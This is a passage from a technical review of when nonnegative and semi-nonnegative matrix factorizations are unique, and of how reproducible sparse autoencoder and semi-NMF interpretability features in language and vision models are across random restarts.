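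The version that Fu and colleagues recommend minimizes det(WᵀW), the squared volume spanned by the features, subject to X = WH and H ≥ 0. Each feature's coefficients must also add up to a fixed total, or the features could shrink while their coefficients grew. If the true features are linearly independent and their coefficients are sufficiently scattered, the solution recovers the features up to order and scale. Any alternative dictionary WQ has |det Q| times the original volume. Sufficiently scattered coefficients ensure that this factor is at least 1, and that it equals 1 only when Q reorders the features.

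This theorem does not require the features to contain zeros, and it allows them to have negative entries. It therefore applies to semi-NMF, which never has a unique solution without an extra rule. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) maximizes the volume spanned by the coefficients instead. For exact fits the two rules are equivalent, so the solution is unique under the same condition. For noisy data, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies a version of the condition in which the coefficients must surround a slightly wider cone.

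Fu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model, spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. AnchorFree, a method designed to have a uniqueness guarantee, found five distinct topics, including the scandal, a strike at General Motors and the NBA final. AnchorFree's word lists are cleaner, but this doesn't establish that the articles met the guarantee's conditions.

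A minimum-volume method selects the smallest dictionary that fits the data, whether or not the true coefficients are scattered. If they aren't, that dictionary can be wrong. In the two-neuron example, the smallest dictionary is (7, 5) and (5, 7), although the data came from (3, 1) and (1, 3). A stable result from such a method could therefore come from the preference for minimum volume alone.

### Penalizing energy

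Another way to choose among factorizations is to prefer those with small activations and weights. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) use this preference in *Convex Efficient Coding* to derive what they describe as the first necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in a form of semi-NMF.

They assume that each data vector is x = As, where s contains the true sources and the columns of A play the role of features. A network encodes x as z = W₁x + b₁ and must reconstruct it exactly as x = W₂z + b₂. Every entry of z has to be nonnegative. Among all networks that do this, training selects the one that minimizes

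average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

where λ sets the cost of large weights. The question is when each hidden neuron in the optimal network depends on at most one source.

The answer involves an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources. Shift each source to have mean zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that it extends at least as far above zero as below. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the sources, G = AᵀA, and μⱼ the distance from zero to the lowest value of source j. The ellipse consists of the points x with xᵀF⁻¹x = 1, where

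F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ

and D is a diagonal matrix with

Dⱼⱼ² = (Σⱼⱼ + μⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (λGⱼⱼ).

The formula simplifies on the diagonal to Fⱼⱼ = μⱼ², so the ellipse fits exactly inside a box that extends from −μⱼ to μⱼ along each axis j. The ellipse's tilt depends on how the sources are correlated and on the angles between the columns of A.

Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimal network separates the sources if and only if the smallest convex shape containing all the source vectors also contains this ellipse, with the two boundaries touching only along the axes. If the sources are independent and the columns of A are perpendicular, the convex shape is a box and the condition holds. If certain combinations of source values never occur, the box is missing corners and the ellipse may extend outside it. The angles between features can also affect the result. In one of their simulations,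 the network separated the sources when the features were perpendicular but mixed them when the features pointed partly in opposite directions. In another, it separated the sources when the features pointed partly in the same direction but not when they were perpendicular.

The condition depends on the unknown sources and on A, so a researcher can't evaluate it from the activations alone. It also describes the optimum of one particular penalty, and exact fits with a higher penalty still exist. Finally, the theorem requires an encoder without a ReLU and fewer sources than data dimensions, so it doesn't cover a typical SAE.

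In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) obtain a related result for the neurons of a classifier. They assume that the inputs come from nonnegative hidden variables with exponential distributions, and that there are exactly as many neurons as variables. If the activations are nonnegative and have a fixed variance within each class, then among the networks with the best possible classification loss, the one with the lowest average squared activation represents each variable with its own neuron. Every neuron in such a network would already be a feature, so a dictionary would be unnecessary. In their simulations, networks with ReLU outputs gradually approached this arrangement, while networks with linear outputs kept mixing the variables. The result was much worse when the hidden variables could be negative.

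### Sparsity and larger dictionaries

SAEs select dictionaries mainly by sparsity. If there are no more features than neurons, sparsity can support a uniqueness theorem like the one for minimum volume. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a result by Hu and Huang that allows coefficients of either sign. The analyst again minimizes the dictionary's volume, but also limits the sum of the absolute values of each feature's coefficients.

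The condition applies to the rows of true coefficients, one per feature, each scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1. Any mixture of these rows with weights whose squares sum to 1 must have absolute values that sum to more than 1, unless the mixture is one of the original rows, possibly with its sign reversed. When this condition holds, the true coefficients are sparser than any other such mixture, and minimizing the volume recovers the dictionary.

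When there are more features than neurons, the features must be linearly dependent, and the same activations can have several sets of coefficients. With the three features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation vector (1, 1) could be the third feature alone or the sum of the first two.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, which is 3 in this example. If at most s features are active on any input and the spark is greater than 2s, the dictionary and the activations together determine the coefficients. Two different solutions would differ by a combination of at most 2s features that cancels to zero, which the spark condition rules out. In this example, the condition allows only one active feature per input, so feature 3 is the only explanation of (1, 1).

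With m neurons, any m + 1 features are linearly dependent, so s can be at most m/2. For 512 neurons, this generous limit would allow up to 256 active features. But verifying the spark directly for s = 10 in a dictionary of 4,096 features would require testing every group of 20, or about 10⁵⁴ groups. The condition also does not rule out near-dependence. Two almost parallel features can satisfy it, even though a little noise would make it impossible to tell which was active.

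The spark condition on its own determines the coefficients for a known dictionary, but not the dictionary itself. For the harder problem of determining the dictionary, Zhou and Klindt cite Hillar and Sommer (2015). Zhou and Klindt's own theorem concerns a classifier whose labels depend on a compressed version of sparse hidden variables. If the compression satisfies the spark condition and the network is large enough and optimally trained, the network preserves that structure, so a sparse decoder can recover the variables.

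In their synthetic experiments, the hidden variables were harder to recover when the dictionary also had to be learned. A supervised sparse decoder recovered them almost perfectly at all three sparsity levels tested. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active. The unsupervised case is closer to training an SAE, where the researcher has no true variables to learn from.

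### Checking the conditions from data

A researcher can test whether fitted coefficients are sufficiently scattered by finding the longest vectors whose entries sum to 1 and whose dot product with every input's coefficient vector is nonnegative. The condition holds if the only solutions are the k vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Finding these vectors is NP-hard in general, but Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, solved the problem in reasonable time on synthetic data and hyperspectral images when k was not too large.

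In plain NMF, if both factors of one exact solution are sufficiently scattered, no other solution exists, so checking that solution is enough. Checking a minimum-volume solution is less reliable, because the theorem requires the true coefficients to be scattered and the researcher has only the fitted ones. With two features, the minimum-volume dictionary always consists of two of the inputs, up to scale, so the fitted coefficients pass the check even when the dictionary is wrong.

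In *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025) test whether any separable factorization could have produced the data. They scale each word's row of frequencies to sum to one, so that it describes how the word's use is distributed over the documents. If each of the K topics has an anchor word, every scaled row is a weighted average of the K anchor rows, so all the other rows can be reconstructed from them.

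They turn this into a search for a matrix C, with one row and one column per word, that satisfies CP = P, where P is the table of scaled frequencies. The entries of C must be nonnegative, its diagonal entries must be at most 1 and sum to K, and no entry may exceed the diagonal entry in its column. They prove that such a C exists if and only if some factorization with K topics has anchor words.

Observed frequencies are noisy, so the test measures how closely an allowed C can satisfy the equation. To set a threshold for the discrepancy, the researchers fit a model that has anchor words, simulate new documents from it many times, and calculate for each simulation an upper bound on the discrepancy that sampling noise alone would produce. They reject the anchor-word assumption if the observed discrepancy exceeds the 95th percentile of these bounds.

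With two topics, a factorization with anchor words always exists, so the assumption that there are anchor words cannot be tested. With more topics it can be, but the test becomes weaker as the vocabulary grows. In simulations with four topics and no anchor words, the test rejected the assumption every time for a vocabulary of 10 words but only 42% of the time for 100. When anchor words were present, it rejected the assumption between 0% and 5% of the time. In transcripts of 148 Federal Reserve meetings, the test rejected the assumption for discussions of monetary policy strategy but not for discussions of economic conditions, where the estimated anchors, such as "foreign", were easy to interpret.

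A version for activations could replace words with neurons and documents with inputs. The computation is feasible for small layers. The test statistic took about two minutes to compute for the Federal Reserve vocabulary of 200 terms and about one minute for the vocabulary of 150, and a layer with 256 neurons is not much larger. Testing for pure inputs would take far more computation, because C would need a row and a column for every input, or about 400 billion entries for the 640,000 columns from the chess network.

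The statistics are harder to transfer because activations have no natural noise model like the one for word counts, which treats each document as a random sample of words. Running the same network on the same input normally gives the same numbers, so the difference between X and WH mostly reflects the ways the network isn't a sum of k features. A researcher would need a model of that error to set a threshold. The test also requires nonnegative data and a known number of features no larger than the number of neurons, which excludes most SAE dictionaries.

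If a valid test failed to reject the hypothesis of pure neurons, this would mean only that some dictionary with pure neurons is compatible with the data, and the network's real features might still be different. Rejecting the hypothesis would rule out pure neurons for that number of features, but the factorization could still be unique for another reason, such as sufficient scattering.

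## Semi-nonnegative factorization of language model activations

Researchers who factorize the activations of language models mostly use semi-NMF. As the cone argument showed, plain semi-NMF never has a unique solution. A short proof for two or more features shows exactly how a dictionary can change. Write w₁ and w₂ for two of the features, h₁ and h₂ for their rows of coefficients, and a for any number above 0. Then

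w₁(h₁ + a·h₂) + (w₂ − a·w₁)h₂

= w₁h₁ + a·w₁h₂ + w₂h₂ − a·w₁h₂

= w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

The new coefficients h₁ + a·h₂ are still nonnegative because they are sums of nonnegative numbers, and the new feature w₂ − a·w₁ is allowed to have entries of any sign. Unless the two features are multiples of each other, every value of a gives a different direction for feature 2.

In plain NMF, the same replacement works only until an entry of the feature becomes negative. In semi-NMF, a has no upper limit, and as it grows, feature 2 rotates from w₂ towards −w₁. If the original two features are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine similarity between the old and new feature 2 is 0.71 for a = 1 and 0.32 for a = 3. A dictionary of 100 features has 9,900 ordered pairs that allow such a replacement.

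Feature 2's steering direction changes, but its coefficients don't, so its top inputs and label stay the same. Feature 1 keeps its direction, but its coefficients now include a multiple of feature 2's, so its top inputs and label can change.

Reconstruction error gives little help in choosing among these solutions. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show how to turn any factorization with k features and unrestricted signs into a semi-NMF with k + 1 features and the same product. The extra feature is minus the sum of the others, so all the features sum to zero. Adding the same amount to all of an input's coefficients therefore leaves the product unchanged, and one can add enough to make them all nonnegative. For nonnegative data the extra feature is usually unnecessary, because a simple transformation of the SVD gives the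 best semi-NMF. Gillis and Kumar write that in such cases "it is not clear what semi-NMF brings to the table", and suggest adding structure, such as sparse coefficients.

Barez and colleagues list uniqueness guarantees among the strengths of NMF, citing the theorem for separable data. That guarantee does not extend to semi-NMF, so any claim that semi-NMF features are reproducible must be supported by the extra structure a researcher adds or by an experiment.

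### Factorizing MLP activations

In the main study of semi-NMF in language models, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) added a limit on the number of neurons per feature and applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They first titled the paper *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They later retitled it *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, and it appeared under that name at the ACL conference in July 2026.

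To generate the training text, they sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write 10 sentences about each. They ran the 200 sentences through a model and recorded one layer's MLP activations for every token. The matrix has one row per neuron (14,336 for Llama) and one column per token (probably only a few thousand). They extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 features, so the largest dictionary has twice as many features as there are sentences. Text about other concepts could yield a quite different dictionary for the same layer.

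The algorithm starts from random values and alternates between Ding and colleagues' two updates. Shafran and colleagues add a winner-take-all rule, which keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each feature and sets the rest to zero. They keep 1% of the entries for Llama, or about 143 neurons per feature, and 5% for GPT-2, which has fewer neurons. They also normalize the coefficients and rescale the features to compensate.

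Gillis and Kumar point out that the multiplicative update for the coefficients, like Lee and Seung's, cannot change an entry once it reaches zero, and that it may stop at a point that small changes could still improve. Both weaknesses make the result depend on the starting values.

### Detection and steering results

Shafran and colleagues first tested whether features respond to the concepts they seem to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from its top inputs, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average, so a positive score means that the feature aligns more closely with the fitting sentences.

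In most of the layers tested, more than 75% of the semi-NMF features had positive scores. The scores were about as good as those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of 100-feature SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. The comparison with the small SAEs is less informative because they trained poorly. Their features were active too often when sparsity was weak, and many were never active when it was strong. Scores generally rose with the size of the semi-NMF dictionary, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell.

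To steer the model, the researchers gave it the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature as it generated text. They tested both the feature and its negative at seven strengths, set by how far the intervention shifted the model's predictions. Eight samples per setting gave 112 completions per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each completion expressed the concept and how fluent it was. On a sample of 50 ratings, its scores correlated strongly with human ratings, at 0.8.

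They compared semi-NMF with both kinds of SAE and with difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept. They used 72 sentences of each kind. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Steering in early layers expressed the concepts well but damaged fluency, which lowered the combined score.

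These results are good evidence that many of the features are useful directions for steering. But both tests measure a feature against a description of that same feature, and in later layers the description came from the words that the feature's direction most directly promotes or suppresses. This was true of all the methods, so the comparison between them is fair. However, a different dictionary would have received its own descriptions and could have scored just as well.

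### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also used the dictionary to study how groups of neurons combine. They factorized activations from 200 sentences about units of time and compared the features for the seven days of the week. All seven shared a core of strongly weighted neurons. The Monday to Friday features shared additional neurons, as did the two weekend features. Randomly chosen features overlapped little with any of the day features.

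They then amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day name's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The core neurons raised the logits of all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. The neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's own logit by 0.5 (Tuesday) to 4.5 (Thursday) and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit, and Saturday's neurons raised Sunday's.

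Amplifying a given set of neurons has the same effect on the network whichever dictionary suggested the set, but the division into core and exclusive neurons depends on the dictionary.

The same caution applies to the hierarchies that Shafran and colleagues found by factorizing the features into fewer, broader ones. They tested these hierarchies by comparing the tokens that broad "parent" features promote with those that their more specific "children" promote. In Llama, a parent's 50 most promoted tokens included on average 46% of its children's top tokens, compared with 5% for randomly paired features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchies are not artifacts of the factorization. But the second factorization rebuilds each child from the parents, so parent and child vectors resemble each other by construction, and we should expect some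 overlap in the tokens they promote. Comparing hierarchies from several starting points would be a stronger test.

### What the 1% rule prevents

The winner-take-all rule blocks most of the replacements that make plain semi-NMF non-unique. If two Llama features each use 143 neurons and share none, then w₂ − a·w₁ is nonzero at 286 neurons, twice the limit. Cutting it to 143 would remove half of its nonzero entries and make the fit worse.

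The protection weakens when features overlap. Let each feature use its full allowance of s neurons, and let the two share c of them. Subtracting a multiple of one from the other gives 2s − c nonzero entries, minus any that cancel exactly. The result stays within the limit in two cases:

- If the features use exactly the same neurons (c = s), every value of a works, just as in plain semi-NMF.
- If they share at least half their neurons, a particular value of a works when s − c or more of the shared entries have the same positive ratio in both features, because these entries all cancel at once.

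A core of shared neurons is the kind of structure that can satisfy the second condition. As an example, take six neurons and a limit of four per feature. Two core neurons are active on both Monday and Tuesday, two others only on Monday, and two only on Tuesday. All active neurons have activation 1. Both of these dictionaries then fit perfectly:

| | Core neurons | Monday neurons | Tuesday neurons | Active on |
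|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A, feature 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Monday |
| Dictionary A, feature 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Tuesday |
| Dictionary B, feature 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Monday and Tuesday |
| Dictionary B, feature 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | Tuesday |

Dictionary B is the replacement with a = 1. Counting shared neurons in dictionary A would reveal the core. But in dictionary B, the two features share only the Monday neurons, and the Tuesday feature contains no core neurons.

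Exact cancellation like this is unlikely with real activations, where the ratios between entries vary. But researchers accept approximate fits, so nearly equal ratios may be enough. Overlap also becomes more common as dictionaries grow. With the 1% rule, the average neuron belongs to one feature in a dictionary of 100 and to four in a dictionary of 400. With the 5% rule for GPT-2, the averages are five and 20.

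The rule therefore makes semi-NMF much more constrained, but it does not guarantee a unique factorization. The uniqueness theorems for minimum-volume dictionaries and sparse coefficients don't apply, because the rule limits the neurons in each feature and places no condition on how the coefficients are distributed.

### Equal scores and equal features

Shafran and colleagues state that their method is robust to initialization. In an appendix, they compare random starting values with starts from an SVD and from k-means, and report the average scores of the resulting features. Similar averages show that a user can expect features of similar quality from any of the three starts, but the features themselves may still differ.

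Suppose, for example, that a layer has four neurons and the text covers four topics, with one token per topic. Each token activates its own topic's neuron at 3 and the other three neurons at 1. We look for two features, each limited to one neuron.

One run might choose neurons 1 and 2, and another might choose neurons 3 and 4. Both dictionaries leave a squared error of 24 out of a total of 48, and no other choice gives a lower error. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 3/√12, about 0.87, with the token on its own topic and 1/√12, about 0.29, with any other. If the neutral sentences are about the other topics, every feature in both dictionaries gets a detection score of ln 3, or about 1.10. The two dictionaries therefore have the same average score, even though every feature in one is perpendicular to every feature in the other.

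Similarly, whenever the text contains more recurring patterns than the dictionary can hold, each run may recover a different set of equally clear patterns. A reader of one dictionary would not learn about the patterns missing from it.

In a more extreme case, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. It reports that SAEs trained on the random copy can also achieve high detection scores, even though their features do not recur across random seeds. Features can therefore score highly on such a test even if they depend entirely on the starting values.

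Comparing reconstruction errors has the same limitation, because it shows only which start leads to a better fit. In Gillis and Kumar's experiments on synthetic matrices with 80 features, random starts ended on average 5.5% above the best error possible without sign constraints, and k-means starts ended 1.9% above it.

### Comparing features across starts

A direct test would compare the features themselves. A researcher would keep the activation matrix, the number of features and the 1% rule fixed, and run the algorithm from perhaps ten random starts. They would then match the features of each pair of dictionaries one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity. Ten dictionaries of 100 features each would give 45 comparisons and 4,500 similarities. With only 200 sentences of text, the test should take little compute.

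The report should include the distribution of these similarities as well as their average. Between dictionaries A and B above, the matched features have similarities of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The average would be the same if both features had changed moderately, but the conclusion about feature 1 would be different.

Comparing only the vectors would also miss part of the change. Feature 1 has the same vector in both dictionaries, but in one it is active only on Monday and in the other it is active on both days. The test should therefore compare the matched rows of coefficients too. It also needs each run's error, to separate equally good alternatives from runs that fit worse, and a baseline for how similar matched features would be by chance.

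No study published by late 2026 appears to have run this test on semi-NMF features from a language model's MLP layers. The closest results come from image networks. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of dictionary four times each, changing only the random seed. On the image network DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the average matched similarity was 0.925 for semi-NMF and 0.542 for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input.

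This result is encouraging for semi-NMF, but other measurements in the same comparison make it harder to interpret. The semi-NMF dictionary explained 67% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the SAE. At least two of its features were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Its stable rank, the features' total squared length divided by the largest amount along any one direction, was only 5.4, compared with 142 for the SAE. About 19% of the semi-NMF total therefore lay along a single direction. When features are this concentrated, each one is easier to match closely, even if the runs have not recovered the same set. Fel and colleagues also controlled sparsity with a penalty on the coefficients, so their result provides little evidence about the 1% rule.

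Stability results also depend on what changed between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the stability of archetypal SAEs, the method Fel and colleagues proposed, to identical initialization in every run. They add that the choice of activation preprocessing can make cosine similarities harder to interpret. Their criticism does not concern the semi-NMF result, but any test of robustness to initialization has to use different initial values.

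*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports the full distribution of feature stability for plain NMF. The study factorized each image model's representations from five starting points and scored how closely each feature recurred, using a measure based on squared cosine similarity and adjusted for chance. Across 8,100 features in total, the median score was 0.84, the middle half lay between 0.75 and 0.90, and the full range was 0.23 to 0.995. Most features recurred in similar form, but a few hardly recurred at all, which an average would not have shown.

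For language models, the nearest example is a very small SAE in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), with a dictionary of 15 features for sentences written by the reasoning model ORZ-7B. The researchers retrained it with five seeds and matched the features between every pair of runs. The mean similarity was 0.886, and 93.3% of the matched pairs were above 0.7, so on average one feature in 15 had no good counterpart. This suggests that dictionary is stable, but we can't infer from it how a semi-NMF dictionary of 100 or 400 features would behave.

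Later work on semi-NMF still relies on other measures. *DUNE* (2026) uses semi-NMF as a baseline on nonnegative activations, with a dictionary eight times the size of the layer and a sparsity penalty on the coefficients, and chooses the settings by reconstruction and sparsity. As with large SAEs, the choice of dictionary then depends mostly on the penalty.

Barez, Shafran, Geva and colleagues recommend that SAE studies report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. The case for doing the same with semi-NMF is strongest when researchers use the features to change a model. For example, the erasure procedure in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* uses Shafran and colleagues' method to choose which neurons' weights to edit. If a different initialization gave the feature for the target concept a different group of neurons, the procedure would edit different weights.

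## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is retrained

Several groups have retrained SAEs from a new random start and compared the features. Semi-NMF has not yet been tested this way on language models. The two methods share sign constraints, but their differences could make an SAE either more or less stable than semi-NMF.

Sparsity makes an SAE more constrained than semi-NMF. In semi-NMF, subtracting a multiple of feature 1 from feature 2 always gives another solution, but it makes feature 1 active on every input that contains feature 2. A tight limit on active features usually prevents this in an SAE, unless feature 1 was already active on all those inputs, as a "dog" feature would be on inputs that contain a poodle. An SAE must also compute its activations with a fixed encoder formula, a constraint that semi-NMF lacks.

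The size of the dictionary has the opposite effect, because having more features than dimensions gives an SAE many more ways to reconstruct the activations. Retraining results for SAEs are therefore related evidence but don't directly test NMF or semi-NMF. In the DINOv2 comparison, for instance, semi-NMF features were much more stable than those of a TopK SAE.

### Matching features across runs

Each run numbers its features differently, so a researcher first has to decide which ones correspond. One-to-one matching, which the Hungarian algorithm computes efficiently, pairs every feature in run A with a different feature in run B. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature in A with the most similar feature in B, even if several features in A share a match. It needs less computation, but if A contains two near-copies of a feature that B contains once, both copies count as matched.

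Most studies then count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between the two vectors. At that angle, one vector accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The threshold is still far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions has a similarity of only about 0.14.

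Chance similarity can be higher for real activations, because features may all point partly towards the activations' average. Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found a mean similarity of 0.36 between the cluster centres. After they subtracted the average activation, it fell to 0.002. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares its matched similarities with those of two random dictionaries of the same size. This baseline is useful, but the features in random dictionaries don't share a tendency to point towards the average activation.

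A threshold also hides how close the matches are. In *Position* (2025), Song and colleagues propose reporting an average over the matched pairs instead.

An SAE feature has a decoder vector, which is the column of W used to rebuild the activations, and an encoder vector, which helps determine when the feature is active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two SAEs with the same dictionary can give the same input very different coefficients.

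### Features with no counterpart

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the encoder vectors one to one across SAEs, matched the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

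Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two runs with about 131,000 features, on an MLP in the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Similarity scores clustered at high and low values, so most features had either a close counterpart in the other run or nothing similar.

The share of features without a counterpart in another SAE fell only slowly as the number of SAEs grew. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features might have no counterpart however many SAEs are trained.

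Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the feature would be active on a passage. The feature's similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. On average, though, features shared by more runs had better descriptions.

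Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, runs of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, overlapped more than runs of TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found more overlap with TopK SAEs. According to Brzozowski and Chung, different numbers of dead features may explain part of the conflict. Dead features are never active, so training has little effect on them and they are unlikely to match between runs.

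An L1 penalty could increase stability by selecting among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. For example, a dictionary might have perpendicular features of length one for "dog" and "poodle", and an input might have coefficients of 2 and 1 on them. Another dictionary could replace the poodle feature with an equal blend of the two, also of length one. The same input would then have a dog coefficient of 1 and a blend coefficient of √2, and the reconstruction would be identical. Both versions use two active features, so a TopK rule does not distinguish between them. An L1 penalty is lower with the blend, because the coefficients sum to 2.41 instead of 3. Different runs are then more likely to agree, but because of the penalty rather than anything in the activations.

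How much the features vary between seeds also depends on what the SAE is trained to reproduce. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with L1 penalties on GPT-2. Different seeds gave similar features when the SAEs had to reconstruct the layer's activations, but quite different features when they only had to preserve the model's output. The features were similar again when the SAEs had to match both the output and the activations of later layers. Braun and colleagues infer that many different sets of features can produce the same output.

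### Which features come back

A single match rate does not show whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or only some are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues addressed this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-2's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Each SAE had 16,384 features for 768 dimensions and allowed 64 active features per token. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

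The reappearance probability of a feature in one reference run is the fraction of the other 95 runs that contain a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. This matching was many-to-one, but one-to-one matching produced almost exactly the same set of matched features.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features were far from this average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

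Unstable features often respond to spellings, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in those of 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy, on a test set with equal numbers of each.

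The researchers measured how much the features matter by setting some coefficients to zero and checking how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations. They also put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both reconstruction and prediction.

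This fits with how training works, since the loss only weakly constrains the direction of a feature that hardly affects it. But the test averages over all tokens, so an unstable feature could still be important on the few inputs where it is active.

The same experiment on other types of SAE, again with 16,384 features, shows that stability often comes at a cost:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
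|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The L1 SAEs were by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. These results support Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than L1 SAEs do.

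### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature does not reappear after retraining, the new dictionary may not cover that part of the activation space, or it may cover it with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation.

Effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was roughly 450 to 500 for the unstable features and 620 for an equally large set of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features in other runs almost as well as each run's own main directions did. This comparison is most informative for a small number of directions, because a random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture 59% of a random vector's squared length.

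A synthetic experiment shows how shared subspaces can cause instability. The researchers made 100 features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 in a single plane and letting the other 80 point in any direction. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned for the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although the subspace they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

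However, different choices of direction within the plane can't fully explain the reappearance rate. If a run learned 20 directions spread around the plane, nearly every direction in the plane would be within 46 degrees of one of them, so the rate would be close to 100%. The learned features must have bunched together or mixed with directions outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiment shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that this mechanism produces every unstable feature in a real model.

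Researchers also tested whether combining several runs produces a better dictionary. They pooled the features from different runs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. An SAE built from the 16,384 most reproducible features and then trained briefly, on about 2 million tokens, explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same time.

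The pooled dictionary contained far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one. But the brief extra training made some of its features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also gives a consensus of the runs but doesn't show which combinations of features form complete alternative dictionaries.

### Why match rates range from 1% to 93%

Other studies report match rates far outside the range of 30% to 75%. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied pruning, which sets some of a language model's weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on each original and pruned model, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between seeds. By contrast, 93.3% of features matched for the 15-feature SAE in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models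 Learn When*.

| Language model | Features | Training data | Rule for a match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 430,122 sentence averages | One-to-one, above 0.7 | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion tokens | Best decoder match, at least 0.7 | About 75% |
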